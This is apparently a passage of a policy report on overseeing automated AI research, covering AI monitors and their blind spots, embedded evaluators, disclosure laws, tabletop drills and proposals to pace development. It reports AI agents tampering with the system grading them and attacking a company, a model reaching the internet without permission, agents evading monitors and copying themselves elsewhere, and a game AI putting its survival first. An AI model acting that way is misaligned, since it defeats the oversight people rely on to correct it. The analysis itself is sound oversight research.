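If 100,000 transcripts are one or two in every thousand, the agents produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw at most about one in a million of them. A billion decisions a month is about 230 million a week, or only a few per transcript. Either the transcripts are short, or the offline system covers many agents whose decisions are not counted in the billion.

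AI already makes nearly all the routine judgments about whether Anthropic's agents are behaving properly. One question in the agenda is what will "eventually" govern AI systems that improve themselves. For everyday decisions at Anthropic, other AI systems already do, and people handle the exceptions. Human review has grown slowly. The Oxford and SaferAI study, which Help Net Security covered in June, found that Anthropic's staff reviewed roughly 30 summaries a week. The later figure of 50 may not count the same thing, but a rise from 30 to 50 is small compared with the growth in Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which was more than 250-fold between January and September.

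People could not read every decision when 30,000 agents make a billion a month, which is one per agent about every 80 seconds, day and night. Sending people more alerts would not necessarily help either. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. People could study 50 cases a week properly, but if Anthropic chose that number to suit its reviewers' time, it would stay at 50 even if the number of serious cases doubled.

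### What the monitors miss

These figures don't include the number of harmful actions that got through. Suppose 1,000 of August's decisions, or one in a million, were harmful. The table compares two hypothetical monitors that each block 21,300 actions, close to Anthropic's total.

| | Good monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless actions blocked by mistake | 20,400 | 21,200 |
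| Total blocked | 21,300 | 21,300 |
| Harmful actions missed | 100 | 900 |

Both monitors would have 100% coverage, a latency of seconds and the same block rate, but the poor one would miss nine times as many harmful actions. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave. A low block rate is equally consistent with that claim and with a monitor that fails to recognise misbehaviour.

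Changes in the block rate are just as ambiguous. If Anthropic reported next year that it was blocking one decision in 94,000, half the earlier rate, its agents might have improved or the monitor might have become less strict. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that companies tend to trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They also point out that a new model behaves differently from the old one as soon as it is in use, while the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them.

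Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the system did not flag is a poor way to estimate what it misses when problems are rare. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained a problem. With at least 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean 50,000 bad ones.

Chan and colleagues propose a better test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment and counts how often its monitors notice. If the monitors caught all of 100 attempts, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 3% of attempts of that kind. The estimate may not apply to unprompted sabotage, which may not resemble what a model does on instruction. A second proposal is to pick finished pieces of AI work at random and record which defects people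 eventually find in them, how serious they are, and whether anyone had reviewed the work. This measures the oversight gap directly, but the results may come months late.

Anthropic's 100% coverage also applies only to agents on one platform, although that platform is the most used. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposes that a developer demonstrate three separate claims for outsiders to check: that its monitors cover every place where it uses AI internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside its control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last claim is necessary because companies often build monitors from their own models.

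Good monitoring results this year would not guarantee good results next year. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic's September post reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Within AI-driven AI research, the share was about 12%. Safety work here includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model.

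These estimates are conservative, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, because Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Some safety research also depends more on people's expertise than on chips, as Business Today notes, so 6% of the computing power does not mean 6% of the effort.

However, a single week is weak evidence of a company's priorities. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing power every week and all other research uses 94. If a large training run ends and the other research drops to 44 units, safety's share doubles to 12%, even though safety research still uses only 6 units. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so large runs may well have been under way that week. A year of weekly figures would smooth out these swings and show whether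 safety research was keeping pace as total computing power grew. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together.

Even so, the difference between 6% and 12% shows that the AI-driven fraction of computing must be twice as large for safety research as for all research, whatever the actual fractions are. This may help safety research keep up with faster progress elsewhere. It also means safety teams relied on AI more than other teams did, so AI was doing a good deal of the research that is supposed to make AI trustworthy.

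### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's employees build the monitors, decide which cases people should see and choose what to publish. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, is the body best placed within the company's structure to oversee them.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety, and doubts that it will act as a safety check. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the co-founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust's power to choose directors is considerable, since a board can replace a chief executive, but it is poorly suited to smaller decisions, such as how many flagged transcripts people should read. The trustees would also first need to know that something was wrong, and much of what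 they know comes from the company, including the Institute.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is responsible below board level. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. In their composite developer, one named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but no named role could withdraw that approval. Someone inside each company may well have these duties, but outsiders cannot hold that person responsible until the company identifies them.

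### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and proposed a more independent check. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Five days later, Anthropic said the evaluators would also verify its safety practices and report incidents.

The right to publish was contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

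On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access the company was developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
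| 2 | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 | METR |

In the top two tiers, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. For METR, redactions must also fall within narrow categories set in advance. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's separate study of Anthropic's speed, which let the company remove anything nonpublic. They are better still than the terms of another review published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR did not change its conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens confidence, because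 the public would not hear of a review that the company had blocked.

The six METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries about leaks of the architecture, since evaluators may also work for other developers, but aims to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough. This exception could be important for recursive self-improvement, because if Claude designed a much better architecture, evaluators who could not see it would struggle to judge how large the advance was or whether anyone at Anthropic understood it.

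Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot refuse them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and was not legally required to let it in.

Independence is a bigger problem with the first partner Anthropic announced. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should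 have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

METR would use its own funding and takes none from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people can assess frontier AI research, and many of them know one another, so some ties are probably unavoidable. Using several evaluators with different connections would help. By mid-October Anthropic was in talks with other evaluators, including the AI company Hugging Face, but those arrangements were still at an early stage.

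Other developers have made similar promises. OpenAI has announced a pilot with Apollo Research. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems and work with an independent evaluator. The pledge is voluntary. Without uniform rules, evaluators face what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

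### Disclosure rules for AI used inside a laboratory

Laws about AI products may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, but California's SB 53 does. It requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, with quarterly summaries, according to Help Net Security. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass this law and two other transparency laws, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. He says the aim was to make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and critical incidents, so that legislators could later use that evidence to write more precise rules.

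Quarterly summaries may be too infrequent for automated research. In the illustration in the previous section, the share of research that Claude leads rises from 26% to 67% in one quarter. A developer could also meet a duty to report catastrophic risk by concluding that the risk was low, without reporting the measurements behind that conclusion, such as the share of research that AI leads or the results of any test of its monitors.

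The public still depends on companies to release such details voluntarily. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this complaint in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026 and argued for transparency requirements. Companies have released more since then. Anthropic plans to update its figures regularly, and OpenAI said in September that it would publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models and disclosed six cases. But Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard methods for measurements like these, which makes companies hard to compare.

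Chan and colleagues want governments to collect several figures in confidence, including the number of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. The true number could be much higher than the reported one, since the systems may try to avoid detection. A laboratory with excellent monitors might report 50 incidents in a quarter while a careless one reported none, so a regulator would also need to know how well each laboratory's monitors performed in tests.

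## Rehearsing an intelligence explosion

Better monitors and reports to regulators would tell people more about automated research, but someone would still have to act on the information, perhaps within days. In the agenda, Anthropic asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and what tabletop exercise would test the decisions of "lab leadership, boards, and governments". As of early December 2026, no developer, including Anthropic, appears to have publicly reported running such an exercise.

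*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they assumed that Democrats would then move quickly to shut AI down. Most of the effort went into educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but its statement does not mention a sudden acceleration of research. Anthropic declined to comment. A company could be ready for congressional hearings after a blackout without knowing who has the authority to postpone a training run.

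### How a tabletop exercise works

RAND, an American research organization, has published detailed accounts of its "Day After" exercises, which last two hours and involve 10 to 16 players, who do not need to prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the players act as the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate its head.

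The scenario has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have since spread around the world and begun taking control of factories. The players decide again, and the facilitator asks them to reassess their first recommendations. In some sessions, they also discuss what someone could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several runs.

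Releasing the scenario in stages forces people to commit themselves before they know what is going on. Someone who reads the whole story at once can easily believe they would have suspected the AI agents from the start.

Fifty people played across four runs in 2025. Seven were current or former senior officials of the kind the scenario depicts, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted varied players because they were exploring a problem nobody understands well. But because most players were analysts, the runs provide little evidence of how the real officials would perform. The scenario also has no roles for a laboratory's management or board, whose decisions the Institute wants to test.

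### Discussions and tests

RAND's exercises produce lists of the questions that divided the players, the abilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wanted someone to write. Players cannot pass or fail. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such discussions from "evaluation games", in which someone judges the players against a standard. The agenda describes an exercise that "actually tests" decision-making, which calls for an evaluation. A fire drill is an evaluation, because people fail it if they must leave the building within three minutes and take five.

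Drills for an intelligence explosion would need to include some false alarms, in which the apparent speed-up is a statistical fluke. Otherwise, a management team could pass by stopping training at every warning. Even with false alarms, a team that decided by tossing a coin would pass a single drill half the time. It would have only a 6% chance of passing four in a row, but chief executives are unlikely to take part in that many.

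Judging the procedure therefore makes more sense than judging the final choice. Organizers can learn from a single run whether a warning reached the board within two days, or whether the directors heard from the analyst who disagreed with it.

### What players did when AI progress was fast

The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, runs an exercise directly about an intelligence explosion. In the forecast, AI systems become more useful for AI research than the best human researchers, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played roles that included the US president, a chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and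 his dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

This exercise brings together more of the relevant people than RAND's does, but its AI abilities rise at the pace of the forecast, so the players practice responding to an explosion without first having to decide whether one has begun. Anthropic's leaders would have to make that decision using measurements as ambiguous as METR's.

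*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND scenario, in which players had to judge uncertain claims about AI progress. They first heard that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Then a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold that it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. The players needed to know whether these claims were true and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly.

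The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Players who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage favored responses so aggressive that officials would have to bypass normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups had received the same briefing, and a better one might have narrowed their disagreement only a little.

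The American company in that scenario approaches the government because it wants something, but a company that has measured a worrying acceleration may prefer to keep quiet. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members while criminals used a fictional, government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials depended on the information the developer chose to share, and had no agreed point at which the attacks became a national crisis. In the second turn, a freely downloadable competitor appeared with the same abilities and few safety constraints, so the officials lost the leverage they had through the first developer. A government that persuaded only one laboratory to slow down could lose leverage in a similar way.

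In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players had trouble determining whether China or a rogue AI had launched the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but to get China's help locking down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They looked for "no-regret" measures that would be useful in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also noticed that the government had no detailed plan for shutting down selected systems, and that most of the AI experts they needed worked for companies.

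The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games run over four years. Only four of the games were for AI companies. Governments tended to act slowly and in reaction to events, and attempts at a last-minute deal failed. Racing made the situation less stable. These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, so they are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing how often it happens.

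Many more people have now played such games. Girven reported that RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios by late 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of players in the hundreds and includes industry leaders among the intended players. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. None of these exercises was a joint rehearsal by a laboratory's own managers, directors and government contacts.

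### An unplanned rehearsal

Anthropic and the White House got some real practice in June 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* recounts that the government imposed export controls at 5:23 on a Friday evening, which forced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Officials cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had told them about. They had phoned Amodei and thought he did not take it seriously enough. Anthropic flew staff to Washington for a meeting that Monday, but the models were still offline a week after the order.

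In Mowshowitz's view, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and less capable models could easily find the same weaknesses. This is one commentator's hostile account, but it describes two problems that RAND's players had also faced in their tabletop exercise. Officials had to judge a technical claim that the company disputed, and the two sides disagreed about how urgent the matter was. A drill could have exposed both problems with much less harm.

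### The limits of games

Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". If eight out of ten games ended in a war over Taiwan, that would not mean such a war was 80% likely, because the designers chose the starting point and the players knew it was a game. An exercise also cannot show what a superhuman AI would do. Adler admits that an actual superintelligence would probably have better plans than his.

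Bad results from an exercise are more informative than good ones. If no participant can say who may delay a training run, the company has found a real gap, regardless of how likely the scenario is. Participants who perform well may have done so because the exercise lasted two hours and no one stood to lose billions of dollars.

### A drill for a doubled pace

This illustrative drill is set in a fictional lab with a board and trustees like Anthropic's. On day 0, the scores of the lab's newest internal model suggest that progress has doubled in speed, which is the lab's early-warning threshold. The plausible range is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. The next large training run starts on day 14, and the closest rival is about three months behind. The lab has told nobody outside because the evidence includes trade secrets.

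| Who decides | Decision | Information needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Report a possible doubling now, or wait for another model's results? | Scores of unreleased models, margin of error, growth in computing power, and the best explanation that does not involve AI | Day 1 |
| Chief executive | Has the company crossed its threshold, and should it brief the government? | The research lead's report with any dissent, estimates of the rival's progress, and the state of the company's security | Day 3 |
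| Trustees | Should an outsider review the evidence? | The same report, straight from the research lead | Day 4 |
| Government | Should it ask the rival for the same measurements, and ask both companies to wait? | A confidential briefing, and officials able to check it | Day 9 |
| Board | Does the training run start on time, start with restrictions, or wait? | The chief executive's plan, the reviewer's first opinion, and the government's answer | Day 12 |

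The government's decision comes before the board's because how much of its lead the company would lose by slowing down depends on how fast the rival is moving. Suppose the company is ahead by three months of progress at the old pace and now moves twice as fast. If the rival is still moving at the old pace, the company can return to that pace and keep its whole lead. If the company stops completely, the rival catches up in three months. But if the rival's pace has doubled too, the company loses its lead in three months by returning to the old pace, or in six weeks by stopping. The company can only guess how fast the rival is moving. A government could ask both companies, though a foreign rival might not answer. Clark told Axios that Cold War rivals "found ways to talk to each other" about dangerous technology and that countries would have to do so again.

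The organizers should add complications as the days pass. On day 5, an analyst shows that a different baseline reduces the estimated speed-up to 1.6. On day 8, a journalist asks about a rumor. In the false-alarm version, the company discovers on day 10 that its newest model had seen some of the test questions during training, and the board must decide whether the remaining evidence justifies a delay. The players should not know in advance which version they are in.

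Some measures make sense in either version, like the no-regret options in RAND's game. On day 1, the research lead can preserve the data, restrict access to the new model and ask an outside reviewer to be available. If the chief executive calls Washington on day 3 and arranging a meeting takes three days, as it did in June, officials have three more days to understand the evidence and decide. They would struggle to do that without technical staff who already have permission to see the evidence.

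Anthropic's trustees depend on the company for much of their information, so their part of the drill needs an added difficulty. In one version, the chief executive could decide not to forward the report, to test whether the trustees still hear of it by day 4. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, had joined the trustees, so they would have some relevant experience to draw on.

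Drills at other companies would need different roles. OpenAI, which has already paused training, has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety and security. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), decisions about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A drill there could establish which decisions must go to the group or the committee, and what happens if a member is unreachable.

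Before the drill, the organizers should write down what counts as success. For example, the report must reach the trustees unedited, the directors must hear the strongest case against the chief executive's plan, and an official with the authority to decide must give the government's answer. The board must also record its decision and reasons before day 14, so the company fails the drill if the training run begins because nobody chose to delay it. Since the drill's figures are fictional, the company could publish the results, including every missed deadline, without the redactions that removed so much of METR's evidence.

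## Ways to slow an acceleration, and who would use them

The board in the drill has to decide whether to delay one training run. The agenda's last, broader question is which "intervention points" would let people slow an intelligence explosion or change its course, and whether companies or governments should hold that power. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed part of their own work for a few weeks, and each had decided for itself when to stop and resume.

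### Four places to intervene

AI research needs chips for experiments, long training runs to turn the results into a new model, and, increasingly, the newest model to do the research. Someone could restrict any of these, or the supply of new chips.

| Intervention point | What it would slow | How soon | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | The search for better algorithms and data | Days | The laboratory's management |
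| Large training runs | The arrival of the next major model | Months, when that model would have been ready | The laboratory's management |
| Use of new models inside the laboratory | AI's contribution to the model after that | As soon as a new model is ready | The laboratory's management |
| Supply of chips | Growth in total computing power | Months to years | Chipmakers, and governments through export controls |

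Cutting the chips available for experiments would take effect fastest, but how much it would slow progress is uncertain. If researchers and chips matter equally, as Cotra assumed, halving the chips would slow algorithmic progress to about 71% of its previous rate. If researchers can't make up for missing chips at all, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two models, the rate would halve. It would also halve if AI did all the research, because the same chips would then run both the researchers and their experiments. A single cut would wear off as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled each year, an example used in Anthropic's policy, a laboratory could run as many experiments as before on half the chips after about eight months.

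Large training runs are few and take months, so a delay is easier to define. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, so the delay slows progress by less than its full length. At the threefold yearly rate, six weeks of research makes algorithms about 13% more efficient, so the model trained from January should be somewhat better than one trained from November would have been.

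Limiting how a lab uses its own new models would act most directly on the feedback loop. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and would let a regulator extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, but it may use the new model for safety and security research during that time once it has judged the model safe to use internally.

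*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests these waits in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could progress to superintelligence. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At the ratio Gould and Bostock found for 60 days, a one-year delay would take a wait of almost six months. The AI Futures Project has raised the idea of a nine-month wait. All of these numbers depend on a forecast of how quickly AI will improve AI, and experts disagree widely about that.

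A waiting period also needs a start date that an outsider can check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the wait start on the day the developer files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so the developer could not later swap in a different model. The wait would apply to any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait, so a developer could not escape the rule by making many small upgrades. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named version, such as to fight a model that was already doing damage.

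Even with a hash on file, an auditor would have to judge what the developer used the model for, and some work, such as developing a better method for finding errors in training data, could make a model both safer and more capable. In its figures on safety's share of computing, Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served both purposes equally. Applying the same rule to the waiting period would close much of the loophole.

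Restricting the supply of chips takes effect slowly because a laboratory keeps the chips it has, and a software intelligence explosion would by definition need few new ones. Governments mostly use such restrictions against foreign competitors. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Tighter controls would not slow research inside an American laboratory, but they might lengthen the American lead and so make it easier for American companies to slow down.

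Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, said research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model. It would do little to slow the feedback loop, which runs on models inside the laboratory, except by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. It would also widen the gap between what a company can do and what outsiders know about.

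Managers control the first three points, but the US government showed with its June export controls on Claude that it can intervene abruptly. That power is blunt, and officials used it in response to a jailbreak, without any measurement of how fast research was moving.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own training. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold.

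OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Agents as busy as those on Anthropic's main platform would make about 13,000 more decisions in that time. Deciding to give the order could easily take hours or days, because someone has to notice the problem, understand it and have the authority to stop work that may have cost millions of dollars. A halt also works only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop agents that had already copied themselves elsewhere.

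The September pause shows that a leading company can stop its largest projects and restart them. It offers little evidence about whether a company would do so during an intelligence explosion, because OpenAI was responding to a containment failure. When a model reaches the internet without permission, nobody disputes that something has gone wrong. A doubling in the pace of research is harder to recognize as a problem because it emerges gradually from noisy data and looks much like success to the company's leaders.

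### The Institute for Progress's "pacing" proposal

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "pace" automated AI research. Their letter did not define "pace", and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to turn the idea into a policy. IFP found empirical support for the letter's claim that companies were getting close to automating their research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing was a good response rested more on qualitative arguments, but IFP thought them serious enough to justify preparing.

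Under the proposal, the government and the companies would first work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would then have incentives to move staff and chips out of that research. It could use them instead to serve customers and build new applications, to make AI systems safer, or to strengthen society's defences, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

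In an invented example, a company uses 50% of its chips to serve customers, 40% for research that makes models more capable and 10% for safety research. After passing a threshold, it might change the split to 60%, 20% and 20%. Safety research would then have twice the chips, and capabilities research half. If chips and researchers matter equally, algorithms would improve 71% as fast as before the shift. If the company's pace had already doubled by then, it would still be about 1.4 times the pace before it doubled. IFP accepts that a paced form of automated research could still improve AI much faster than today.

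Capping the share of computing power that a company uses for capability research is attractive mainly because the company could keep earning money while it slowed down, so it would have less reason to resist. But it could later spend the extra revenue on more chips, and the slowdown would fade unless the rule capped the amount of computing power used for capability research instead of the share.

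IFP wants any measure adopted soon to meet five tests. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, not interfere with the spread of existing AI, impose little burden if the danger proves imaginary, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse. IFP wants the plan written in advance, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. It does not think the automation of research yet justifies shifting resources.

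IFP would leave the choice of thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, for which it recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own threshold, which suggests that setting them will be hard. The regulator would also need good data to know when a company had crossed one. IFP recommends against legally requiring companies to publish measurements of research automation, and relies instead on voluntary disclosure and on CAISI staff stationed inside the companies.

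On the agenda's question of who should hold the power, IFP argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy and authority to shift resources across companies, agencies and markets. Companies can act sooner because they own the machines, but none can make a competitor do the same.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's June report called for the option to slow or pause frontier AI. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify. It thought a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. If only one laboratory stopped, another company would take the lead and little else would change.

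Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons to begin without waiting for everyone. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

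Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or pursue a plan, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so a year of delay would be much more useful now. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he proposed using the time for more reliable operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing.

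The plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. The essay says that pacing does not mean halting training.

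On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt to AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. He may be rejecting only a pause that China ignores. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and suspects that he would not.

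### How to check that a rival has stopped

Arms control is an imperfect precedent for a verified pause. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each check that the other had destroyed the missiles it banned. Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Chips used to serve customers can also train a model, so finding them doesn't show what they are being used for. A country that cheated while the others waited could take the lead.

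IFP describes four techniques that might help:

- Meters in a data centre could record its power use, from which inspectors would infer what kind of work the chips were doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips could confirm specific claims about that work without revealing the rest.
- Inspectors could re-run a small sample of the computations to see whether they matched what the owner had declared.
- An AI system trusted by both sides could read confidential records, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

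If a data centre declares 100,000 jobs a month and 100 of them break the agreement, inspectors who re-run 500 at random each month have a 39% chance of picking at least one of the violations in the first month. Within three months, the chance is 78%. That might deter a government that fears exposure. But re-running works only on declared jobs, in data centres the inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies would have to find the others, using satellite images, informants and records of chip sales.

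None of the four techniques is ready for use. IFP says that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about small clusters of chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats. Until the techniques are ready, a reliable international agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of whole data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing, because nobody could verify more selective limits.

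A full stop would also be easier to verify than a slowdown. If an agreement bans all large training runs, a data centre that runs all its chips on one job for three months is suspicious. If it allows training but limits how much AI may contribute to the research behind it, inspectors have to find out which ideas came from AI. Anthropic's Automation Index shows how hard that is to estimate even inside one cooperative company.

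### Trigger, end and adjudicator

Anthropic's June report says that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the report doesn't specify any of the three.

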